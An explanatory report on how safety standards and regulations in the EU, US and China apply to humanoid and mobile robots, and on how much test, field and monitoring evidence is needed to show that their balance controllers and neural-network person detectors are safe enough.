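| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces | The public, robots steered only by an operator, integration | Committee draft |

None of these standards covers the strain injuries that faster work causes in robotic warehouses, so an autonomous mobile robot can meet every clause of ISO 3691-4 and still bring shelves to a picker fast enough to cause them.

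### The draft for balancing robots

*ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the British standards body BSI's copy of the proposal for ISO 25785-1, says a new standard is necessary because ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. Prather and Keller also conclude that existing robot standards leave a gap, because most assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable at rest.

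The working group started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier with staff in the group. In mid-2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, when the responsible committee comments on it. It still needs a wider vote among national standards bodies and final approval. ISO had announced no publication date by September 2026, but the timetable would put publication in mid-2028.

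The draft covers dynamically stable robots, however many legs, wheels or arms they have, so it includes robot dogs and two-wheeled balancing machines as well as Digit. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power would fall under the rules for other mobile robots.

According to ISO, the draft applies only to workplaces where the public is "excluded or restricted from access". It also leaves out robots whose travel speed and direction are "solely under control of a driver or an operator". A humanoid that normally finds its own way would therefore still be covered if a remote operator occasionally took over, but one that somebody always steers with a handset would not be, even if its own software does the balancing.

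The draft does not cover some hazards found in ordinary warehouses, including those of freezer work, corrosive surroundings and dangerous loads such as acids. A frozen-food warehouse, for example, would have to do its own analysis of how ice on the floor affects a humanoid's balance.

The draft also leaves out integration, which ISO plans to cover in a separate Part 2. Part 1 might require the maker to measure how long the robot takes to stop, but a warehouse also needs to know where to put the fence, when a gate may unlock and how workers should clear a jam. Many accidents with robot arms result from how these things are handled. If work on Part 2 began when Part 1 came out in mid-2028 and also took three years, the rules for integrators would be published in 2031.

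### Would the draft have covered the known injuries?

The table applies the draft's scope to the humanoid incidents described earlier in which a robot struck someone.

| Incident | Why the draft would not apply |
|---|---|
| Girl kicked at a museum in Xiangyang, November 2025 | Public place, and a staff member was steering |
| Engineer kicked by a G1 copying his movements, December 2025 | Probably counts as operator control |
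| Spectator knocked down in Chengdu, February 2026 | Public place |
| Man kicked in the nose by a fallen G1, February 2026 | Public performance |
| Boy struck by a robot's leg in Linyi, March 2026 | Public place |
| Boy kicked at a park in Urumqi, June 2026 | Public place, and staff were reportedly steering |
| Woman's nose cut by a falling robot in Hunan, 2026 | Public place |

Some near misses are closer to the draft's scope. The Unitree H1 that thrashed on a test frame was in a factory, and the incidents alleged in the Figure lawsuit happened at work. But the draft covers robots "used as intended", and a prototype under test may not meet that condition.

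This pattern exists partly because few humanoids work in factories or warehouses yet. A workplace standard is still worth having, because companies plan to take down the fences around much heavier machines. It could also help spectators indirectly if makers put the same stop functions into every version of a robot. But a company that sells a robot only for entertainment would not have to include them, even in a country that made the standard compulsory for industry.

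Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone uses them around the public or untrained people. Shows featuring humanoids have already taken place without such a standard.

### European Union

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, the maker carries out the assessment, signs a declaration that the machine meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark. The regulation requires an independent body to assess products on a short list, which includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with built-in systems that behave this way and perform safety functions.

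A neural network that recognises people in camera images and stops an autonomous mobile robot could need outside assessment. A laser scanner with a fixed program would not need it, and a learned route planner would not either, as long as a separate safety controller does the stopping.

A humanoid's learned balance controller is a harder case. If people nearby depend on the robot standing still, keeping it upright is a safety function. But the wording leaves room for the maker to argue that a network whose training ended before the sale no longer evolves. Engineers usually train a walking policy in advance and then leave it unchanged, so makers could usually make this argument. If it succeeds, the maker could assess the robot's most safety-critical software without any outside check.

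The regulation also bars a self-evolving system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. The records are for the authorities, so they would not automatically help an injured person.

Under the rules on corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate changes. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. A humanoid would probably fail these requirements if anyone within Bluetooth range could take over the computer that controls its walking. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of connected products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Most of its duties apply from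 11 December 2027.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's legal duties, as a warehouse might by retraining its humanoid.

The AI Act overlaps with these rules. As adopted in 2024, it classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, including machinery, that needed outside assessment. High-risk systems need risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment also appears to leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission can add requirements. Either way, the high-risk duties are unlikely to apply to a robot's safety software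 before August 2028. The delay does not affect the Machinery Regulation.

The regulation will apply for about 18 months before ISO 25785-1 is due. Robot Magazine's guide covers five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published. During that time, a maker may still sell a humanoid in Europe but has to justify its safety using general standards and its own tests. The guide also warns buyers that the same humanoid can fall under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. A company should therefore decide on the job before it chooses the machine.

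New EU liability rules could help people after an accident. They cover products, including software, that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Under these rules, a family in the same position as the one in Xiangyang would have a better chance of seeing the robot's logs.

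### United States

No federal agency checks the physical safety of an industrial robot before it goes on sale. The main duty falls on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure workers. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no regulation specifically for robots and instead applies this general duty, along with its rules on machine guards and on cutting off a machine's energy before maintenance.

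OSHA can use a published standard to help show that an industry recognises a hazard. For robot arms, it can cite R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, whose new edition followed the international one in 2025. No equivalent standard covers falling humanoids, but OSHA could use makers' own statements instead. Agility's product chief has said publicly that no humanoid was yet safe to share a space with, so an employer who then let staff work next to a walking humanoid would struggle to claim that the danger was unknown.

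Laws on the pace of work may prevent more warehouse injuries than laws on robots. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that keep workers from taking breaks or following safety law. In 2024, senators introduced a federal bill on quotas, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, but that Congress did not pass it.

The most far-reaching recent federal rule about robots restricts those made abroad. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of products it considers a threat to national security. New models of these devices cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before import or sale. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) cites dependence on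 foreign suppliers, spying and the risk that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". The Department of War can exempt individual products.

The rule covers mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and can navigate at least partly by themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). It therefore includes humanoids and AMRs but not fixed arms. The law firm notes that many see China as the rule's target, though the rule names no country. As written, it applies equally to AMRs built in Denmark and China.

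A robot counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component cost. A humanoid assembled in Oregon from $40,000 worth of parts would fail that test if $15,000 worth came from abroad. Off-the-shelf products can qualify another way. The FCC issued a further notice and updated its answers to common questions on 20 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

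The restriction is poorly aimed as a safety measure. Owners may keep using the robots they have, and shops may keep selling models the FCC approved earlier, so the G1s with known security flaws can stay in use. The rule would not affect an American robot with a shared password, and it does not address falls, contact or stopping distances. It could reduce the risk of a foreign supplier taking over a whole fleet, but a warehouse manager can't use it to judge whether a particular robot is safe to stand next to.

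### China

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. The market regulator approved them in Announcement No. 43 of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Their numbers begin with GB/T, so they are voluntary. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a common simulation platform for testing.

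Most of the published thresholds concern whether a robot can do useful work. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a humanoid should walk steadily at 1 m/s or more on flat ground without a load, grasp a rigid object with one arm in at least 90% of attempts, and update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. A robot could meet all three thresholds and still be dangerous to people nearby.

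One figure that does concern injury is the recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s for a humanoid close to people. This is a recommendation in a voluntary standard, although the newspaper calls it a safety red line. The speed is reasonable for the unloaded robot in the earlier example, which could stop without taking another step, but too high for the same robot carrying a full tote. A limit on walking speed also would not prevent spinning kicks, which caused the injuries in Xiangyang and Urumqi.

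On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. They would cover mechanical safety, electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine and ethics (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). In its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT asks for comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start these projects, not on finished rules. The force or speed limits in a future mechanical standard are therefore still undecided.

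These standards could cover the accidents that ISO 25785-1 leaves out. A mandatory product standard applies to products on sale, so a rental company's dancing robots would have to meet it unless the text exempted them. The standard on data recording might also give investigators the logs they have lacked, if it specifies who may see them.

Press coverage has focused on ethics. 新华网's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, get the user's confirmation before intimate contact, and carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The code could help trace a robot after an accident. Separate guidelines from the science ministry, issued on 30 November, call for human oversight of intelligent robots, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

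China will probably adopt more standards for humanoids. In August, MIIT published a draft plan that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The plan was open for comment until 23 September.

### Should industry write the rules?

Robot makers generally prefer voluntary standards to binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, has asked American policymakers to rely on industry-led safety frameworks and to build on work already under way at ISO and other standards bodies. It adds that Agility is not a neutral party.

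The makers' best argument is that detailed rules can be wrong for a new kind of machine. A law that required every robot to cut its motor power in an emergency would suit robot arms and autonomous mobile robots, but it would make a walking humanoid fall. Novanta therefore wants standards to define the safety outcome and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. Companies also have most of the knowledge about how these machines fail. With an international standard, they don't have to follow different rules in each country.

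The standards for collaborative arms give this argument some support, since they show that industry involvement does not always lead to weak rules. Committees with many industry members adopted contact limits based on the onset of pain, which are strict enough to keep many robots slow.

That record also supports the critics' complaint that standards develop too slowly. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not properly cover collaborative arms. A technical specification followed in 2016, and its contents entered the full standard only in 2025. The humanoid industry plans to move faster. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) predicts that humanoids will leave their cages by about April 2028, a few months before ISO 25785-1 is due. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found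 that safety standards lag behind the technology. An interim specification like the one for collaborative arms could shorten the wait.

A second complaint is that a company can ignore a voluntary standard. Large customers may insist on compliance, but a shopping centre that rents a dancing robot for an afternoon probably will not. Voluntary standards therefore work best where the buyer employs safety engineers, but the injuries so far have happened where the buyer usually has none. Defining the outcome instead of the method does not solve this, because somebody still has to check that the maker has achieved the outcome, and nobody has established how often a humanoid's balance fails.

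Critics also object to who writes the rules. Roberta Nelson Shea, the convenor of the ISO group for industrial robots, works for the robot-arm maker Universal Robots. The centre whose robot won the sprint in Beijing led the drafting of China's standard on humanoid movement. Its head of standards, 鄂磊, told 北京日报 that the thresholds came from repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. Mandatory standards have the same conflict of interest. Unitree, whose robots were involved in several of the injuries, is helping to draft the mandatory ethics standard along with its rivals UBTech and Agibot.

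Standards committees need the robot makers, who understand the machines, but they should also include people who bear the risk, such as warehouse workers. Outsiders should be able to read the resulting standards. A3, the American robotics association, charges $244 for ISO 10218, which a manufacturer can easily afford but which is an obstacle for someone who wants to know whether the robot that injured them met the standard. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The case was about toys, but the same reasoning would apply to a harmonised standard for humanoids.

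## How much evidence shows that a robot is safe enough?

The rarer a dangerous failure has to be, the more evidence it takes to show that a robot is safe enough. Engineers can show that a switch fails less than once in a million hours because they can test many identical switches until they wear out. They have no comparable evidence for a humanoid's balance or for a neural network that detects people. Even if Agility's 65,000 operating hours included no dangerous failure, they would be only about 2% of the hours needed to demonstrate performance level (PL) d from operating experience alone.

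### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure data | How rarely a switch, brake or safety controller fails | Design mistakes and errors by learned software |
| Force measurement | How hard the robot hits at a given speed, in a given posture and with a given tool | How often it hits someone |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
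| Staged trials with dummies | How the whole machine behaves in the situations the team sets up | Rare failures and the way real people react |
| Inspection by an accredited laboratory | Whether one installation meets the requirements on the day | Failure rates, other sites and later changes |
| Field hours | How often things go wrong in real work | Conditions the robot has not met |

Component data can support claims of very low failure rates because parts such as contactors, the heavy switches that cut a robot arm's power, wear out predictably. The maker switches many contactors on and off until a tenth have failed. Suppose that takes 1 million operations and three-quarters of the failures are dangerous, for example because the contacts weld together. A tenth of the contactors would then fail dangerously within about 1.33 million operations, which takes about 183 years at 20 operations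 a day. ISO 13849-1 estimates the average time to a dangerous failure as ten times that, which gives about 6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for one contactor.

Engineers then add up the failure rates of the parts. In the Siemens reference stop, Ding and colleagues list 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the safety controller's processor, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for its input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for its output module. Engineers can get these figures without running the finished machine for a billion hours.

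This method does not work for neural networks, because their mistakes are systematic and do not come from wear. How often a network fails to recognise a person depends on how often difficult images occur, which varies between warehouses.

To measure contact force, a technician lets the robot hit an instrument whose spring and rubber pad imitate a part of the body. The result stays useful as long as a safety controller keeps the robot below the tested speed. For a fall, testers could drop a humanoid onto a crash-test dummy. That would show how bad the injuries might be, but not what happens when a person tries to catch the robot, as the man kicked in the nose in February 2026 apparently did.

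Simulation makes it easy to run many trials. A million simulated stops without a fall would show that the robot falls in fewer than about 3 stops per million in the simulator, but would not show the same for a real floor. One policy for getting up after a fall succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts but failed every time on a real floor.

### Agility's site inspection

In November 2025, Agility announced that a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, which OSHA recognises as competent, had passed Digit in a safety inspection at a customer's fulfilment centre. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, these audits include on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, and for compliance with safety standards and the general duty that OSHA enforces. Agility says the approval allowed it to give Digit the new job of recycling empty totes.

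OSHA recognizes testing laboratories and did not approve Digit, so Agility's description of the robot as a "regulatory-approved asset" goes too far. OSHA's *Certificate of Recognition* for one such laboratory, the Southwest Research Institute, limits its recognition to a defined scope of testing and certification. Agility does not name the laboratory that inspected Digit.

The inspection shows that an outside laboratory examined a working humanoid installation and found it acceptable. Agility acknowledges that these inspections are site-specific. Its deployed robots also work in workcells, so the approval is not evidence that Digit can safely work beside people without a barrier. A visit to one site is too short to measure how often rare failures occur, and the inspectors could not assess software written later.

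A site inspection also suits a fixed machine better than one that moves around. In OEM Magazine's *Live from the Humanoid Robot Forum Day One* (2026), Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says that when one robot moves between stations, engineers can't judge the safety of each station independently. They also have to consider the route between the stations and whoever might be on it.

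### What do 65,000 hours show?

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

*P* = e^(−*λn*)

If the rate were high, a clean record would be unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting *P* to 0.05 gives

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in about 21,700 hours. This is 46 times the limit for PL d, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The true rate could be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to establish that.

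The next table shows how many failure-free hours are needed to support each limit. The last column assumes a fleet of 150 robots, each working 20 hours a day.

| Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours | One robot, day and night | 150 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | 300,000 | 34 years | 100 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | 3 million | 342 years | 2.7 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (PL e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 27 years |

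A single dangerous failure raises the requirement for PL d from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

This calculation is only an illustration for Digit, because Agility has not published how many dangerous failures occurred in those hours. The robots also worked behind barriers, and they were earlier models than Digit 5, which has redesigned legs and no customer hours yet.

Hours are also a poor unit for testing a safety function that is needed only occasionally. If the person detector failed in an empty workcell, the fault might go unnoticed for weeks. Counting the occasions on which the robot needed the function is better, and the same formula applies with *n* as the number of occasions.

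Work behind barriers can provide useful evidence about stopping if engineers count the stops. If somebody opened the gate once every eight hours, 65,000 hours of operation would include about 8,100 stops. If Digit never fell during any of them, engineers could say with 95% confidence that it falls in fewer than about 1 stop in 2,700. That would be much stronger evidence than the 12 trials in the Siemens study. Even the 30 trials per situation that Ding and colleagues planned could not rule out a fall in one stop out of ten. Agility could make its record far more informative by publishing the number of stops and falls.

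### When the safeguard is a neural network

Digit 5 is supposed to work outside the workcell by detecting people and reacting to them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Velagapudi says its response depends on the type of human presence it detects. These are the maker's claims. Agility unveiled the robot in September 2026 and expects the first customers to receive it in the first half of 2027, with general sales at the end of that year. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, cooperative safety is still a development objective.

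An AMR can stop for every obstacle, but a humanoid cannot, so it needs to distinguish people from things. Neural networks that process camera images are good at this, but if the robot stops only when the network finds a person, the network becomes part of a safety function. Human detection is only one of seven problems that Melonee Wise, then Agility's product chief, said in 2025 had to be solved before humanoids could leave the workcell. The others include safe responses, payload control and safe manipulators, according to Tech Briefs.

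Agility plans to run the detection software on IGX Thor, a computer in NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics package of safety hardware and software. The computer includes a small "safety island" with its own power supply, clock and connections. NVIDIA says the island is capable of safety integrity level (SIL) 3, roughly equivalent to PL e.

That grade applies to the computer's hardware and NVIDIA's development process. It does not measure how often a network running on the computer will miss a person. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* advises customers to check the current assessment documents for the applicable configuration and scope.

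### Missed detections

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses both errors for a network that recognises signs while an aircraft taxis. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. It treats a missed sign as insufficient performance by the model rather than a random hardware failure, and sets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ sign-detection malfunctions per taxi operation.

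A similar limit for a robot could apply to each encounter with a person. Suppose people come near a humanoid 20 times an hour and the network is the only thing protecting them. A network that detects 99.9% of them would miss someone every 50 hours on average. To stay below the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, it would have to miss fewer than one person in 20 million. Showing this by testing would take 60 million encounters without a miss. Many misses would be harmless because the robot was moving away or standing still, but not enough to bring a 99.9% detection rate within the limit.

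It might seem that a camera taking many images a second would solve the problem. If a network misses a person in 1% of images and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the person in five images in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

But errors in successive images are not independent, because the images are nearly the same. If the network fails to recognise a worker crouching behind a stack of totes, it will probably fail again a tenth of a second later.

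Suppose one person in 1,000 is crouching like this, and the network misses such people in 90% of images. If it misses everyone else in about 0.9% of images, the overall rate is still 1%. The chance of missing a person five times in a row is now

0.001 × 0.9⁵ + 0.999 × 0.009⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

This is about six million times the first result, although the network's average score has not changed. Almost all the risk comes from the rare cases in which a person is hard to recognise. A test made up mostly of upright adults in good light would hardly measure that risk.

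If totes block the camera's view of the crouching worker, a second network that uses the same camera cannot see the worker either. A different type of sensor in another position helps more. For example, a laser scanner near the floor might detect the worker's feet.

A neural network that detects people in camera images is also harder to test than a scanner. The standard for driverless trucks can specify plain cylinders as test objects because a scanner responds mainly to an object's size, position and surface. A neural network may recognise every cylinder or mannequin in a test and still miss a person in a bulky freezer suit.

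### What a separate safety controller adds

A separate safety controller can handle many faults around the network. In one Halos reference design, cameras on the walls or ceiling monitor the robots' workspace. One program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images. Another combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late. The program that decides whether to slow or stop the robot runs on the safety island, separate from the main processor.

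This design can put the robot in a safe state if the main computer freezes or a light fails. But if the images are normal and the network fails to detect a person standing in the aisle, the safety island will operate as if the aisle were empty. To catch that error, the controller needs another way to detect the person.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends extra measures during operation because, in many applications, developers can't reduce a model's errors to a tolerable level. It judges these measures by the share of potentially hazardous errors they catch. The model can output an estimate of its uncertainty, a separate program can check for implausible outputs, or the designers can change the rest of the system so that it tolerates more errors. For example, a robot that always moves slowly near blind corners depends less on detecting people in time.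 If a network misses one person in 1,000 and the other measures catch 99% of those misses, one person in 100,000 remains unprotected.

NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When external cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. It turns them back on when a worker enters or the camera images become unreliable. NVIDIA says the German testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

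Muting the scanner makes the forklift more productive but makes a missed detection by the cameras more dangerous. Suppose the cameras miss one worker in 1,000 and the scanner misses one in a million. If both stay active and their errors are independent, the forklift fails to detect one worker in a billion. If the cameras can mute the scanner, the forklift fails to protect one in 1,000 of the workers who enter during muting. Inspectors can review the concept to check that the designers have considered this, but the actual miss rate has to be measured in tests of the finished installation.

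NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, which Agility has joined. The laboratory checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly and issues a certificate, which they then take to an independent certification company. An American accreditation body has approved the laboratory, and NVIDIA quotes the head of that body's parent organisation vouching for the laboratory's impartiality. But NVIDIA is inspecting products that contain its own parts. The independent certificate will matter more, and Agility was still working towards one for Digit 5 when NVIDIA announced the arrangement.

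### The standard for AI in safety functions

The general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, according to BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the proposal for a technical specification called ISO/IEC TS 22440. The specification deals with three uses of AI:

- AI that forms part of a safety function, like the person detector in Digit 5
- AI that a conventional safety function guards, like a learned route planner on an AMR with a safety scanner
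- AI that engineers use to design or check safety functions

*Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, says that Part 1 will contain requirements to use alongside the existing standards. Part 3 will contain examples. According to ISO/IEC, it was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Until the specification comes out, companies can refer to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot use it to prove that its detector is good enough.

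Agility Robotics, which is helping to write TS 22440, wants it to follow two principles. The first is that developers should measure how well a model performs, find out why it fails and manage the remaining risk. The second is that they should monitor robots in use for poor performance and new conditions. Both are sensible, but Agility's accounts of Digit 5 do not include a miss rate.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote to a mailing list in October 2025 that anyone defending AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that could have prevented an accident. Both could be true for a humanoid. If a conventional scanner still stops the robot, a camera-based AI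 system that can only trigger extra stops can prevent injuries even if it sometimes misses people. A system that replaces a fence has to be far more reliable.

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. Robot makers face the same problem. Before they can decide whether a detector that misses one person in 10,000 is acceptable, they need to know how many people will come near the robot, how fast it will move and what else will protect those people.

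### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, the main claim might be that a humanoid is safe enough to share one warehouse aisle with trained workers.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
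| The robot misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters without a miss | Nobody in the test was crouching |
| It stops before reaching them | 500 staged stops without contact | The robot was not carrying a load |
| It falls in fewer than 1 stop in 1,000 | 3,000 stops without a fall | The maker has since changed the balance controller |
| The safety controller works if the main computer fails | Component data and deliberate fault tests | Both computers share a power supply |

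Every claim in the table could be true without showing that the robot is safe enough. If 20 people an hour come near the robot and it fails to detect one in 10,000, it will miss someone every 500 hours on average. The engineers would have to add a safeguard, reduce the number of encounters or show that most missed detections are harmless.

It helps to write the safety argument before collecting the evidence. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes this approach for cars, using a life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 in which developers begin with the safety argument and the requirements, and only then prepare data and build the model. A team that decides in advance to test its robot around crouching people cannot quietly drop that test after a bad result.

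The main danger is that people who want to sell or use a machine will look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A humanoid maker could similarly assume that its robot is safe because it has a long record in workcells.

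Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, requires writers to look for reasons their argument might be wrong and answer each one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to cars. For a robot, the search works best if someone outside the company takes part and can see the test failures as well as the successes.

### What survives an update?

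A software update leaves some of the evidence intact and makes some of it obsolete.

| Evidence | New balance controller | Retrained person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure data | Still valid | Still valid |
| Force measurements | Still valid if the safety controller enforces the same speed limits | Still valid |
| Simulation | Run it again | Run it again |
| Stops without a fall | Start again | Still valid if the robot stops in the same way |
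| Encounters without a miss | Check again, because a new gait moves the cameras differently | Start again |

Frequent updates make it almost impossible to rely on field hours alone. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day collects 90,000 hours in a month. If the maker changes the balance controller every month, no version will have more than that, and the upper bound will stay at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The maker would need 5,000 robots to collect 3 million hours before the next update.

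As with security patches, engineers don't have to gather all the safety evidence again if they can show that a change doesn't affect the safety functions. That is hard to show after retraining, which can change every parameter in a network. Suppose an old detector misses 20 people in a test of 10,000, and the retrained one misses 12. The retrained detector is better on average, but if 5 of those 12 are people the old one found, the update has created new dangers for workers in those situations.

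Developers can look for such losses by running every new version on a fixed collection of difficult cases. But if they keep adjusting the network until it passes, it may overfit, meaning that it learns the peculiarities of those cases without getting better at finding people elsewhere. An independent team can check for this by testing the network on a second collection that the developers never see.

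*ARC-2* (2026) proposes continuous compliance, in which engineers manage software changes instead of treating approval as a single event. It draws on earlier work on dynamic safety cases, which engineers revise while a system is in use. For each update, they can trace which safety claims depend on the changed software and repeat only the tests that support those claims. This works only if they have recorded the dependencies correctly. They could easily overlook, for example, that a change to the robot's gait blurs its camera images.

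### Monitoring after release

A large fleet meets rare situations much sooner than a test team does. If each of the 150 robots meets 20 people an hour and works 20 hours a day, the fleet has 60,000 encounters a day. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 would miss about six of them daily. The detector cannot report people it has missed, so another sensor has to find them. The robot could save its camera images whenever a laser scanner detects something that might be a person and the detector does not, for a reviewer to check later.

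The maker can also run a new detector in shadow mode, where it processes the same images as the approved detector but doesn't control the robot. Engineers then compare the two detectors' results. Shadow mode works well for a detector but less well for a balance controller, because the robot's next position depends on which controller is moving it.

Robots in workcells could begin this monitoring before anyone removes the fence. Their cameras can record many encounters with people walking past outside, at little risk. The recordings would show few people bending down beside the robot or reaching across it, so the team would still need staged trials for those situations.

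Monitoring cannot justify the initial decision to expose people to a robot, because it finds some weaknesses only after someone has been at risk. It works better as a condition for expanding the robot's use step by step. A company might start with a few slow robots in one aisle and agree in advance to move the whole fleet back behind barriers after a fall near a person or a certain number of missed detections. Someone outside the sales team should have the authority to enforce that rule, and the company would have to count near misses carefully.
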